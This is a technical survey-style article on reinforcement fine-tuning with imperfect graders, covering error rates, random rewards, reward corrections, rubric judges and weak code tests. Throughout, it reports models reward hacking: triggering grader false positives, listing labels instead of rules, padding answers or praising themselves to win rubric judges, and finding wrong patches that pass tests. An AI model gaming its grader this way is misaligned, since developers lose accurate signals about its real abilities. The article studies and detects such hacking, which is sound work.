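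When the grader accepted near misses, the false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned a reward of 1, so the model had no differences within groups to learn from and training stalled. The model kept what it had learned up to that point.

"Python" did much more damage than "Certainly" because it came with a habit that replaced the arithmetic. The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the sum properly. The model rewarded for "python" wrote Python code that nothing would run, followed by an arbitrary number, and the reward reinforced that whole habit.

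Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect grader would have given the answers containing the trigger. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct, so its true advantage is +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage is about +0.58 if it appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong answers.

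They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, while common phrases with a positive advantage usually caused a stall. Rare phrases with a positive advantage could still spread, because training favoured the correct answers that contained them. Rare phrases with a negative advantage died out before they did any harm.

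The error rate at the start did not predict any of these results. In one comparison, the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer, which halved the accepted range. The grader made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, apparently because the reward pushed them steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. J fails here because it treats the error rates as fixed properties of the grader, when they also depend on which answers the model writes, and training changes those answers.

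Real graders also have triggers. Helff and colleagues, cited in the survey, trained models to infer a logical rule from labelled examples, using a program that checked only whether the stated rule gave the right labels. Models learned to list the labels instead of stating a rule, and one did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A gap between true and measured performance grew from about step 250. A second checker kept the gap near zero by testing the rule on a relabelled copy of the problem, where a memorised list fails. The first checker was an exact program, so avoiding language models as graders doesn't remove the risk.

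A model can't always exploit a systematic error. A wrong reference answer is systematic, but no particular wording will earn the model undeserved reward across many questions. Zhu and Kang found that these wrong answers reduced accuracy steadily instead of causing a sudden collapse. In one study, weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

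Gupta and Joshi build their October 2026 survey around this distinction and conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. This explains why some papers call imperfect graders "good enough" while others find noisy data destructive. Experiments in the first group flipped rewards at random, while those in the second used wrong labels that the model itself tended to produce. But the distinction comes from Egashira and colleagues, who planted one simple fault at a time in an arithmetic task. A real grader may have several faults that interact, and nobody will have a perfect checker to measure them with.

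### Why random rewards seemed to work

If a grader assigns rewards at random, J is zero and the model should learn nothing. Yet Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for this result.

Shao and colleagues attribute this result to the limit on how far an update can change a token's probability, which is proportional to the token's current probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08 because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but the limit restricts rises in unlikely tokens more than in likely ones, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math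 tends to reason in a style that resembles program code, which happens to work well on these problems.

Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that no model could have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall memorized answers.

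Chen and colleagues dispute the first explanation. They calculate that the bias from the limit is too small to teach anything, and they found gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model.

The gains mostly didn't carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. These results fit contamination best, but they don't rule out the other two explanations, and the studies used different prompts, models and limits. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern with a judge whose J was near zero. Training on its rewards improved both Qwen2.5-Math models but lowered the Llama model's average from 12.6 to 8.7.

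All this weakens much of the evidence on grading errors. If a Qwen model improves on an old mathematics test even when the rewards are meaningless, its improvement with a noisy grader doesn't prove that it tolerated the noise. The survey also relies heavily on Qwen models and mathematics, few of its studies trained a model larger than 32 billion parameters, and several of the central results come from a single run. For some developers, the Llama model that collapsed at 30% may be a better guide than the Qwen model that didn't collapse at 40%.

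An easy safeguard is to train one copy of the model on random rewards and another on rewards for format alone. If either copy improves nearly as much on the test as the model from the real run, the test results don't show that the model learned anything about the task from the grader.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a and b, it seems possible to undo their effect. Cai and colleagues propose two ways. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

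(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes about 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.14. A correct answer receives the first value 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so its average reward is exactly 1. A wrong answer's average reward is exactly 0. However, the formula divides by J, so it magnifies the noise in each reward when J is small.

Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction. In a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the corrected rewards are 1.29 for the first answer and −0.14 for each of the others. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use a fixed scale instead of dividing by each group's standard deviation.

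The paper's forward correction needs only b. It gives rewarded answers a weight of b and unrewarded answers a weight of b − 1, or +0.2 and −0.8 in this example. The weights average zero for correct answers and −J for wrong ones, so the model learns entirely by moving away from wrong answers.

To estimate b during training, they send a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small checker. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers. TinyV then checks 60 of the 600 rejected answers and finds 10 of them correct. That implies about 100 wrongly rejected answers in total, so b, the share of correct answers that are rejected, is about 100 / (100 + 400), or 20%. The estimate assumes that TinyV is right and that the rule-based checker accepts no wrong answers.

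The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. "Appeals" means that overturned answers also receive their reward.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| With appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| With appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

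The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker. Appeals alone made three of the four models worse, which is surprising because Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found gains from rechecking rejected answers. The difference may be that they rechecked all of those answers. Here only a tenth went to appeal, so two identical answers in one group could earn different rewards.

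It is less clear that the correction works by removing noise. The forward weight is the reward plus a constant, b − 1, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the average direction of the update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant still matters in practice, with finite groups and limits on each update. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The forward weights also give every answer −0.8 when a whole group fails, whereas ordinary GRPO doesn't change the model in that case. These changes might have helped with clean rewards as well. Another reason for doubt is that the results hardly changed when the researchers deliberately entered the wrong value of b, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.

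In a harder test, the false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, while the false positive rate a was fixed at 20%. J was positive for both kinds of format, yet uncorrected training lowered the average from 20.3 to 17.6. The backward correction raised it to 31.2 and the forward correction to 31.9.

However, Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, even when they gave it the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the model can learn to trigger. There is little reason to expect either to work, since a correction set for a = 0.1 is useless once the model has pushed a to nearly 1.

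### Monitoring a run

The model's answers change during training, so the grader's error rates have to be measured on those answers and not on a fixed test set. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately, at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward.

A developer can estimate both rates by having a person check 100 rewarded answers and 100 rejected ones. Those percentages need converting, because they are shares of the grader's verdicts and not of the wrong or correct answers. Here is an invented run that sampled 10,000 answers at each end:

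| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rewarded | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong answers among 100 rewarded | 10 | 40 |
| Correct answers among 100 rejected | 5 | 5 |
| Estimated a | 4% | 63% |
| Estimated b | 11% | 2% |
| J | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| True pass rate | 31% | 49% |

At the start, 300 of the 3,000 rewarded answers (10%) are false positives. The grader rejects the other 7,000, of which about 350 are correct and 6,650 are wrong. So a is 300 out of 6,950 wrong answers. By the end, the average reward has risen by 50 points but the true pass rate has risen by only 18. The model has improved, but it has also learned to trigger false positives. With 100 answers per check, an estimate of 10% has a standard error of 3 points, which is precise enough to detect a change this large.

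The developer can't tell from two hand checks when the trouble began, so they also need the trusted score at every checkpoint. Huang and colleagues' grades from GPT-4o are an example of such a score, though ideally the questions would be ones the model hasn't trained on. If the reward rises while the trusted score stays flat, training is wasting money and probably reinforcing a trick. If the trusted score falls, it makes sense to stop and go back to the checkpoint where it was highest. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and suggests looking first at the separate parts of the reward and at what the model is doing.

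The trusted test has to be large enough to give reliable results. Verma also describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

Checks also need to be frequent. In one experiment from the survey, 5 of 10 runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the behavior had become fixed within about 170 steps. A developer who tested every 200 steps would have found out too late, and one who tried only a single run would have had a 50% chance of seeing no problem.

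## Open-ended answers without a single correct form

A parser or an equivalence judge needs a reference answer that determines whether a response is right, but many useful tasks have no such answer. A task is open-ended when it has many acceptable answers, a good answer needs several qualities at once, and experts disagree about how to balance those qualities.

Tasks can be open-ended to different degrees. A doctor could explain in countless ways why a patient needs blood-pressure tablets, but the explanation has to be accurate, complete and easy to follow. Doctors would agree on most of the facts but not on how many side effects to mention. With a one-page summary of a court judgment, anyone can check the facts against the judgment, such as which side won, but lawyers would still differ over which of the court's reasons to include. A short story has no facts to check, and editors can disagree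 about which qualities matter at all. A grader can check much of the explanation and the summary but very little of the story beyond its length and other stated limits.

### Comparing the wording

The cheapest substitute for an exact match is a text-overlap score, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. A common version is

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

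Suppose the reference for a legal summary is "The court held that the tenant was not liable for the repairs", which has 12 words. Two answers of 11 words each might be:

- "The court held that the tenant was liable for the repairs."
- "The judges decided the renter owed nothing for fixing the damage."

The false answer shares all 11 of its words with the reference and scores 22/23, or 0.96. The faithful paraphrase shares only four words, three of them "the" and the other "for", so it scores 8/23, or 0.35. Counting pairs of neighbouring words widens the gap, with the false answer scoring 0.86 and the paraphrase 0. If both answers were in one GRPO group, training would push the model towards the false one. Overlap is a reasonable reward only when the wording is nearly fixed, as in a standard legal notice.

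### Using the model's own probability

Another approach keeps the reference answer but drops the checker. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called VeriFree. The model writes its reasoning and stops before the answer. The software then inserts the reference answer and calculates the probability the model assigns to it given that reasoning, which becomes the reward. Training reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. It also trains the model directly on the reference answer, weighted by the same probability.

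Some earlier methods gave the reference answer full weight every time, even when the reasoning led to a different answer. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, those methods still train the model to write 6 after that reasoning. VeriFree gives such mismatches little weight.

When only one string of text is correct, VeriFree's average reward equals that of an exact-match checker. If the model writes the right answer 60% of the time after a given piece of reasoning, the checker gives a reward of 1 on 60% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.6 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that this makes the updates less noisy.

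The equivalence does not hold when an answer has several correct forms. Suppose the reference is "14 days". After one line of reasoning, the model would write "14 days" with probability 0.6 and "two weeks" with probability 0.3. After another, it would write "14 days" with probability 0.7. Any other answer it would write is wrong. The first line of reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the second only 70%, but the second gets the higher reward because only the probability of "14 days" counts. According to Gupta and Joshi, adding equivalent answers to VeriFree's references helped only slightly.

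VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro from 33.3% to 46.9%. The model reached 47.0% when a trained checker supplied the rewards, so VeriFree did about as well without needing to run a checker. This result may not carry over to legal summaries, which are very different from multiple-choice questions.

Longer references cause another problem. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. If a reference has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 0.005. *RLPR* (2025) instead rewards the average probability per token, which is 0.9 in this example. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, this reward ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based checker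 and 61% for a rule-based one.

But an average can hide a low probability on a crucial word. If the model gives "not" a probability of only 0.01 in that 50-token reference, the average falls from 0.90 to 0.88, even though the model's reasoning points to the opposite conclusion. *DARL* (2026) notes that these methods assume a capable model can evaluate its own outputs consistently. They also assume that one reference can stand in for all the good answers, which is plausible for a diagnosis but not for a short story.

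### Checks that can only reject

Some checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a program can check whether every passage quoted in a legal summary appears in the judgment. A summary with an invented quotation fails, but one with only genuine quotations may still misstate the result.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call such checks one-sided. They measure two things: how many rejected answers are really wrong, and how many accepted answers are wrong as well. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results were:

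| Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests for CodeContests programs | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Format and domain rules for logic puzzles | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| The model looking for errors in its own mathematics | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The two 100% figures follow from the definition, because these checks test conditions that every correct answer must meet. Ordinary GRPO would reward every logic answer that passed the check, although nearly three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

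Xu and colleagues' method learns only from rejected answers, by lowering the probability of each one. This push fades once the answer is less likely than it was under the starting model. The push is also proportional to the share of answers in the group that passed. If two answers out of eight pass, each of the six rejected ones gets a quarter of the full push. If none pass, the method makes no update, because there would be no sign that the model can produce anything better.

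With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved averaged 52.9% across five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 46.9% for the untrained model. Results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter model, although GRPO did slightly better on one mathematics benchmark. The measure is generous, since one correct attempt in 16 counts as solving the problem, and it favours methods that keep a model's answers varied.

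The researchers could score all five benchmarks against correct answers, so the results don't show how well the method works for prose. It should help remove invented quotations and stories that exceed a word limit. But among the answers that pass, nothing steers the model towards a clearer summary or a better story, so the method can raise the minimum standard more easily than improve the best answers.

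### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria and gives each one a weight. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

A rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches the reference is ordinary pass/fail grading. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medicine and science using longer rubrics, with a separate one for each prompt.

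One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts). The reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

Suppose one answer recommends 150 and explains the risk in two sentences. Another quotes the patient's blood values, calculates the 780, describes the acidosis as severe and recommends giving the whole amount at once. The table shows the scores for both answers, using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues set for essential, important and optional criteria and for avoiding a known pitfall. The last column shows the scores from a lenient judge that gives credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion.

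| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Overdose, strict judge | Overdose, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
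| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Doesn't ignore the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 5.3** | | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| **Reward** | | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

A strict judge scores the safe answer above one that recommends five times the right dose, while a lenient judge does the reverse. Even the strict judge gives the overdose about a third of the marks, because the rubric scores the working separately from the recommendation. A developer could prevent this by giving marks only to answers that recommend the safe dose.

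The dataset also lists numerical weights, from 5 for an essential criterion down to −1 for the pitfall. These add up to 21, but a perfect answer would score 22/21 if they were used directly in the formula, because the −1 lowers the total weight and a perfect answer avoids the pitfall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding the absolute value of a negative weight to the score when an answer avoids the fault, then dividing the score by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

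Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up the weights, but it loses some of the rubric's main advantage because the developer can no longer see which criteria produced the score.

### Who writes the criteria

Someone has to write a rubric for every prompt, and experts are expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of their rubrics, usually from a reference answer. To compare rubrics by different writers, they used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

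| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge gives a score with nothing to compare | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics were 3.9 points more effective when the model had a reference answer, and they did about as well as rubrics written by people. The paper claims that even the weakest rubric was significantly better than comparing answers with a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points. The advantage of having a reference also depends on who writes the rubric. In another experiment, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2%.

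A fixed list of general criteria, such as "is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Models scored 37.2% whether or not they were trained with criteria describing pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that it is hard for a language model to predict which mistakes will matter.

*Compute as Teacher* (2025) removes the need for a stored reference answer as well. It synthesizes a substitute, which the original model turns into yes/no criteria. Rubrics can then be made for tasks where nobody has written any answers, but a fact missing from the substitute will probably be missing from the criteria too.

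Another way to write criteria is to look at bad answers first. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes collecting answers of varying quality to each instruction and having a model list the ways they could fail. In a manual review of 50 instructions, this method produced the better checklist 56% of the time, while writing the checklist from the instruction alone did so 38% of the time. Language models are bad at judging exact requirements, such as using a letter three times, so short programs help to grade these.

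### When the judge misapplies a criterion

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits or misstates something important. The total error is the sum of the two:

reward − true quality = (reward − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − true quality)

A better judge reduces only the first bracket. In the bicarbonate example, a stricter judge would not give the answer with the overdose credit for criteria it only half met. But even a perfect judge would not deduct marks from a complete answer that also included an invented drug interaction, because the rubric has no criterion for that.

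Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, tried to measure the two errors separately. They compared possible training judges with a panel of three much stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the share of all verdicts in which a judge disagreed with the panel's majority:

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
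|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The paper calls these false positive and false negative rates, but together with the rate of agreement they add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts, like Cai and colleagues' percentages. The true rates must therefore be higher. If answers met about 30% of the medical criteria, roughly what Mahmoud and colleagues report for the untrained model, GPT-4o mini's false positive rate in medicine would be about 15% and its false negative rate about 23%.

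They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had started to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also learned to exploit the weak judge in medicine.

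The medical run with the weak judge also did worse on HealthBench, which was not used in its training. Its score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the run with the strong judge kept most of its improvement to the end.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of these mistakes, they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, they gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, they accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the exact claim. Splitting a criterion such as "names the drug and gives the dose" into two should therefore prevent some errors whichever judge is used.

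The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, its members matched the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, scoring between 79 and 82 on a 100-point measure of agreement. GPT-4o mini, the weak judge, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, which is clearly worse, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with the panel suggests. Other judges vary more widely. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where accuracy ranged from 56% to 85% and guessing would have scored 50%.

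In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added faults to a judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubric scores plus a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for its own answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In both datasets, it exploited a feature sooner if that feature had appeared more often in good answers early in training, presumably because training had been reinforcing the feature along with the good content.

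Rubric training on medical questions raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the reward included a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1 instead. The biases tested were larger and simpler than most natural ones, so these runs show how much damage a bias can do but don't measure how often such damage occurs.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for rubric errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model before and after training with the strong medical judge. The three panel members read pairs of answers and chose the better one, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

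After training, the model's answers were about 2.8 times as long. On seven-point scales, the judges without the rubric scored them 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The answers' overall score fell by 1.02 points.

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric's author can list facts that belong in an answer far more easily than every false statement that doesn't. But this evidence is a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics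 to see whether the problem went away.

The 78.4% also depends on the instructions given to the judges. In the version without the rubric, conciseness was one of five qualities to consider. The judges were to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that rubric training had produced. No people took part in this comparison, and each configuration had only one training run.

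Compared with the weak judge, the strong judge reduced the drop in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. But judges without the rubric still preferred the trained science model only 37.6% of the time. Judge errors therefore caused much but not all of the harm.

A rubric can also include criteria that are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the criteria reduced a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out did much less harm.

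Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training that takes little compute. At each checkpoint, the developer puts the rubric in the model's prompt, samples some answers, and measures how much less likely the model would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end. Because the method takes the rubric as the goal, it can't detect whether the rubric has left something out.

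In the same measurements, untrained models that could see the criteria scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, higher than any trained model scored without seeing them. The models could already write answers that met most of the criteria, so training had to teach them which criteria to expect. A developer who can state the same criteria for every request may get more from putting them in the prompt than from training.

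### Do rubrics solve the problem or bring back an old one?

Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a way to extend RFT to tasks with no single right answer. They contrast rubrics with the reward models used in preference tuning, which tend to learn superficial features such as length and formatting. The opposing view is that a language model judging a list of criteria is still an imperfect model of what people want, so training against it will lead to the same problems.

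The best evidence for rubrics comes from comparisons that use the same judge with and without a rubric. With GPT-4o mini as the judge during training, adding a rubric raised the HealthBench score from 23.9% to as much as 35.9%. HealthBench is also based on rubrics, and GPT-4o mini graded it in the paper's main comparison, which favours models trained this way. However, training with a rubric also raised GPQA-Diamond scores by up to 7% relative to training on the judge's scores without one, and that test's multiple-choice questions leave little room for a judge's preferences.

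Checklists had a similar effect on instruction following. On InFoBench, which tests whether answers meet detailed requirements, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 78.1 before training, 76.1 after training on a judge's overall scores and 84.1 after training on the same judge's checklist scores. Training with two specialised reward models gave scores of 82.0 and 83.5. Both reward models predict people's preferences more accurately than the checklist, but training with them lowered the model's score on another instruction-following test, while training with the checklist raised it. Training with one of the reward models gave by far the best score on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, so the paper's title overstates the result.

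This comparison doesn't show whether checklists are harder to exploit, because all these models were trained with DPO on pairs of answers collected in advance. In RFT, a model produces new answers throughout training, so it can keep finding weaknesses in its judge.

The evidence from RFT itself supports the sceptics more. Training on preference rewards is known to make answers longer, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, medical answers grew to 2.8 times their original length with a strong judge and 4.1 times with a weak one. They also cite earlier work in which models wrote long self-evaluations to persuade the judge. A stronger judge may hide the problem instead of solving it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which models trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the more trusted judge used for evaluation. One model reached a win rate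 of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark.

Rubrics have one clear advantage over a learned reward model because developers can read and change them. When early checklist training led models to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary material. With a reward model, they would have had to collect new comparisons and retrain it. But such repairs work only for faults that somebody has noticed, and the pitfall criteria that Gunjal and colleagues generated in advance had no measurable effect.

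The case for rubrics is therefore strongest for tasks like the medical explanation and the legal summary, where experts can agree on many of the criteria and check each one against known facts or a source document. The case is weak for the short story. In Wang and colleagues' runs, every model trained on rubrics, including those without an added bias, scored lower on a general writing test than it had before training, although none had trained on creative writing.

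A developer can check for rubric errors by having experts compare answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. Fifty comparisons would be enough to detect a preference as strong as the 78% that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

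## Code: from passing tests to judging quality

Code is one of the easiest answers to grade, because a grader can run it and check what it does. One set of tests can accept thousands of different correct programs, however they are written. When OpenAI recommended RFT for code, success usually meant that the result compiled, passed tests or matched a schema. But tests cover only part of what makes code good. In the Interconnects post, Lambert wrote that a comprehensive grade would also cover efficiency and documentation. Programmers also care whether a colleague can read the code and change it later.

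A small task illustrates most of the difficulties. The model must write a function, `repeated_ids`, that takes a list of customer IDs and returns each ID that occurs more than once. For the list [7, 3, 7], it should return [7].

### Grading by execution

The grader extracts the code from the model's response and copies it into a sandbox, an isolated environment that usually blocks network access and limits memory and running time, since a faulty program may never stop. It then runs the tests, each of which supplies an input and compares the program's output with the expected output. The grader turns the test results into a reward, which is either all-or-nothing or the share of tests passed.

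The prompt may include some of the tests, such as the example [7, 3, 7]. If the grader used only those, a program that always returned [7] would pass. Hidden tests prevent this by using inputs the model hasn't seen, such as an empty list.

Changes to existing software need two sets of hidden tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes real problem reports from open-source projects, along with the code change (patch) a developer wrote to fix each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets. The tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. Those in the second, the regression tests, pass both before and after the developer's fix, so a failure means a model's patch has broken something. The model's patch must pass every test in both sets.

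Rewarding the share of tests passed would work badly here. If a task has two tests for the fix and 98 regression tests, a patch that changes nothing passes the 98 regression tests and earns 0.98. A developer who wants to give partial credit should require the regression tests to pass before giving any reward, and count only the tests for the fix.

The sandbox can cause errors of its own. A correct program may exceed the time limit on a busy machine, and OpenAI notes that some of the original SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python.

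### Tests that accept wrong programs

Suppose a program should list each repeated ID once, but it adds an ID to its result every time that ID reappears. It correctly returns [7] for [7, 3, 7], but it returns [5, 5] instead of [5] for [5, 5, 5]. This incorrect program earns the full reward unless a test includes an ID that occurs at least three times.

Researchers have known for years that such gaps are common. The HumanEval programming exercises came out in 2021 with only a few tests each. In 2023 Liu and colleagues expanded the tests 80-fold, which lowered models' pass@k scores by up to 19.3–28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi.

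That lowered test scores, but it didn't show how weak tests affect training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, both trained with GRPO on the same 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. One version was rewarded for passing MBPP's own tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing a separate, automatically generated set of about 105. Zhang ran each version five times and fixed the main analysis in advance.

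The version trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward. On new problems, graded by the larger test sets, it finished only 0.20 points behind, and the true loss was probably below 0.75 points. So the weak tests greatly inflated the reward, with little sign of harm to the model. However, both versions gained only 2 to 3 points on new MBPP problems, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a quarter of the benefit of training.

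The harm was probably small because the model didn't learn to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set stayed about the same throughout training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. When a right and a wrong program both passed, they earned the same reward, so nothing pushed the model towards the wrong one. But in about 12% of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the larger test set.

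Zhang also checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the larger test set. Only 47.57% of them were wrong. Most of the others ran out of time or failed because of faults in the larger set, such as inputs that the exercise didn't allow.

A developer can find weak tests before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model, running the ones that pass the existing tests against a stronger set, and measuring the share that fail. In Zhang's experiment, tasks with a higher share tended to produce more undeserved rewards later, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test sets removes about half of those rewards.

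These results come from small models trained on short exercises, mostly for 400 steps. Larger tasks leave more room for error. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models search for wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. The tests were the same for both models, so the percentage depends on which model searches as well as on how weak the tests are.

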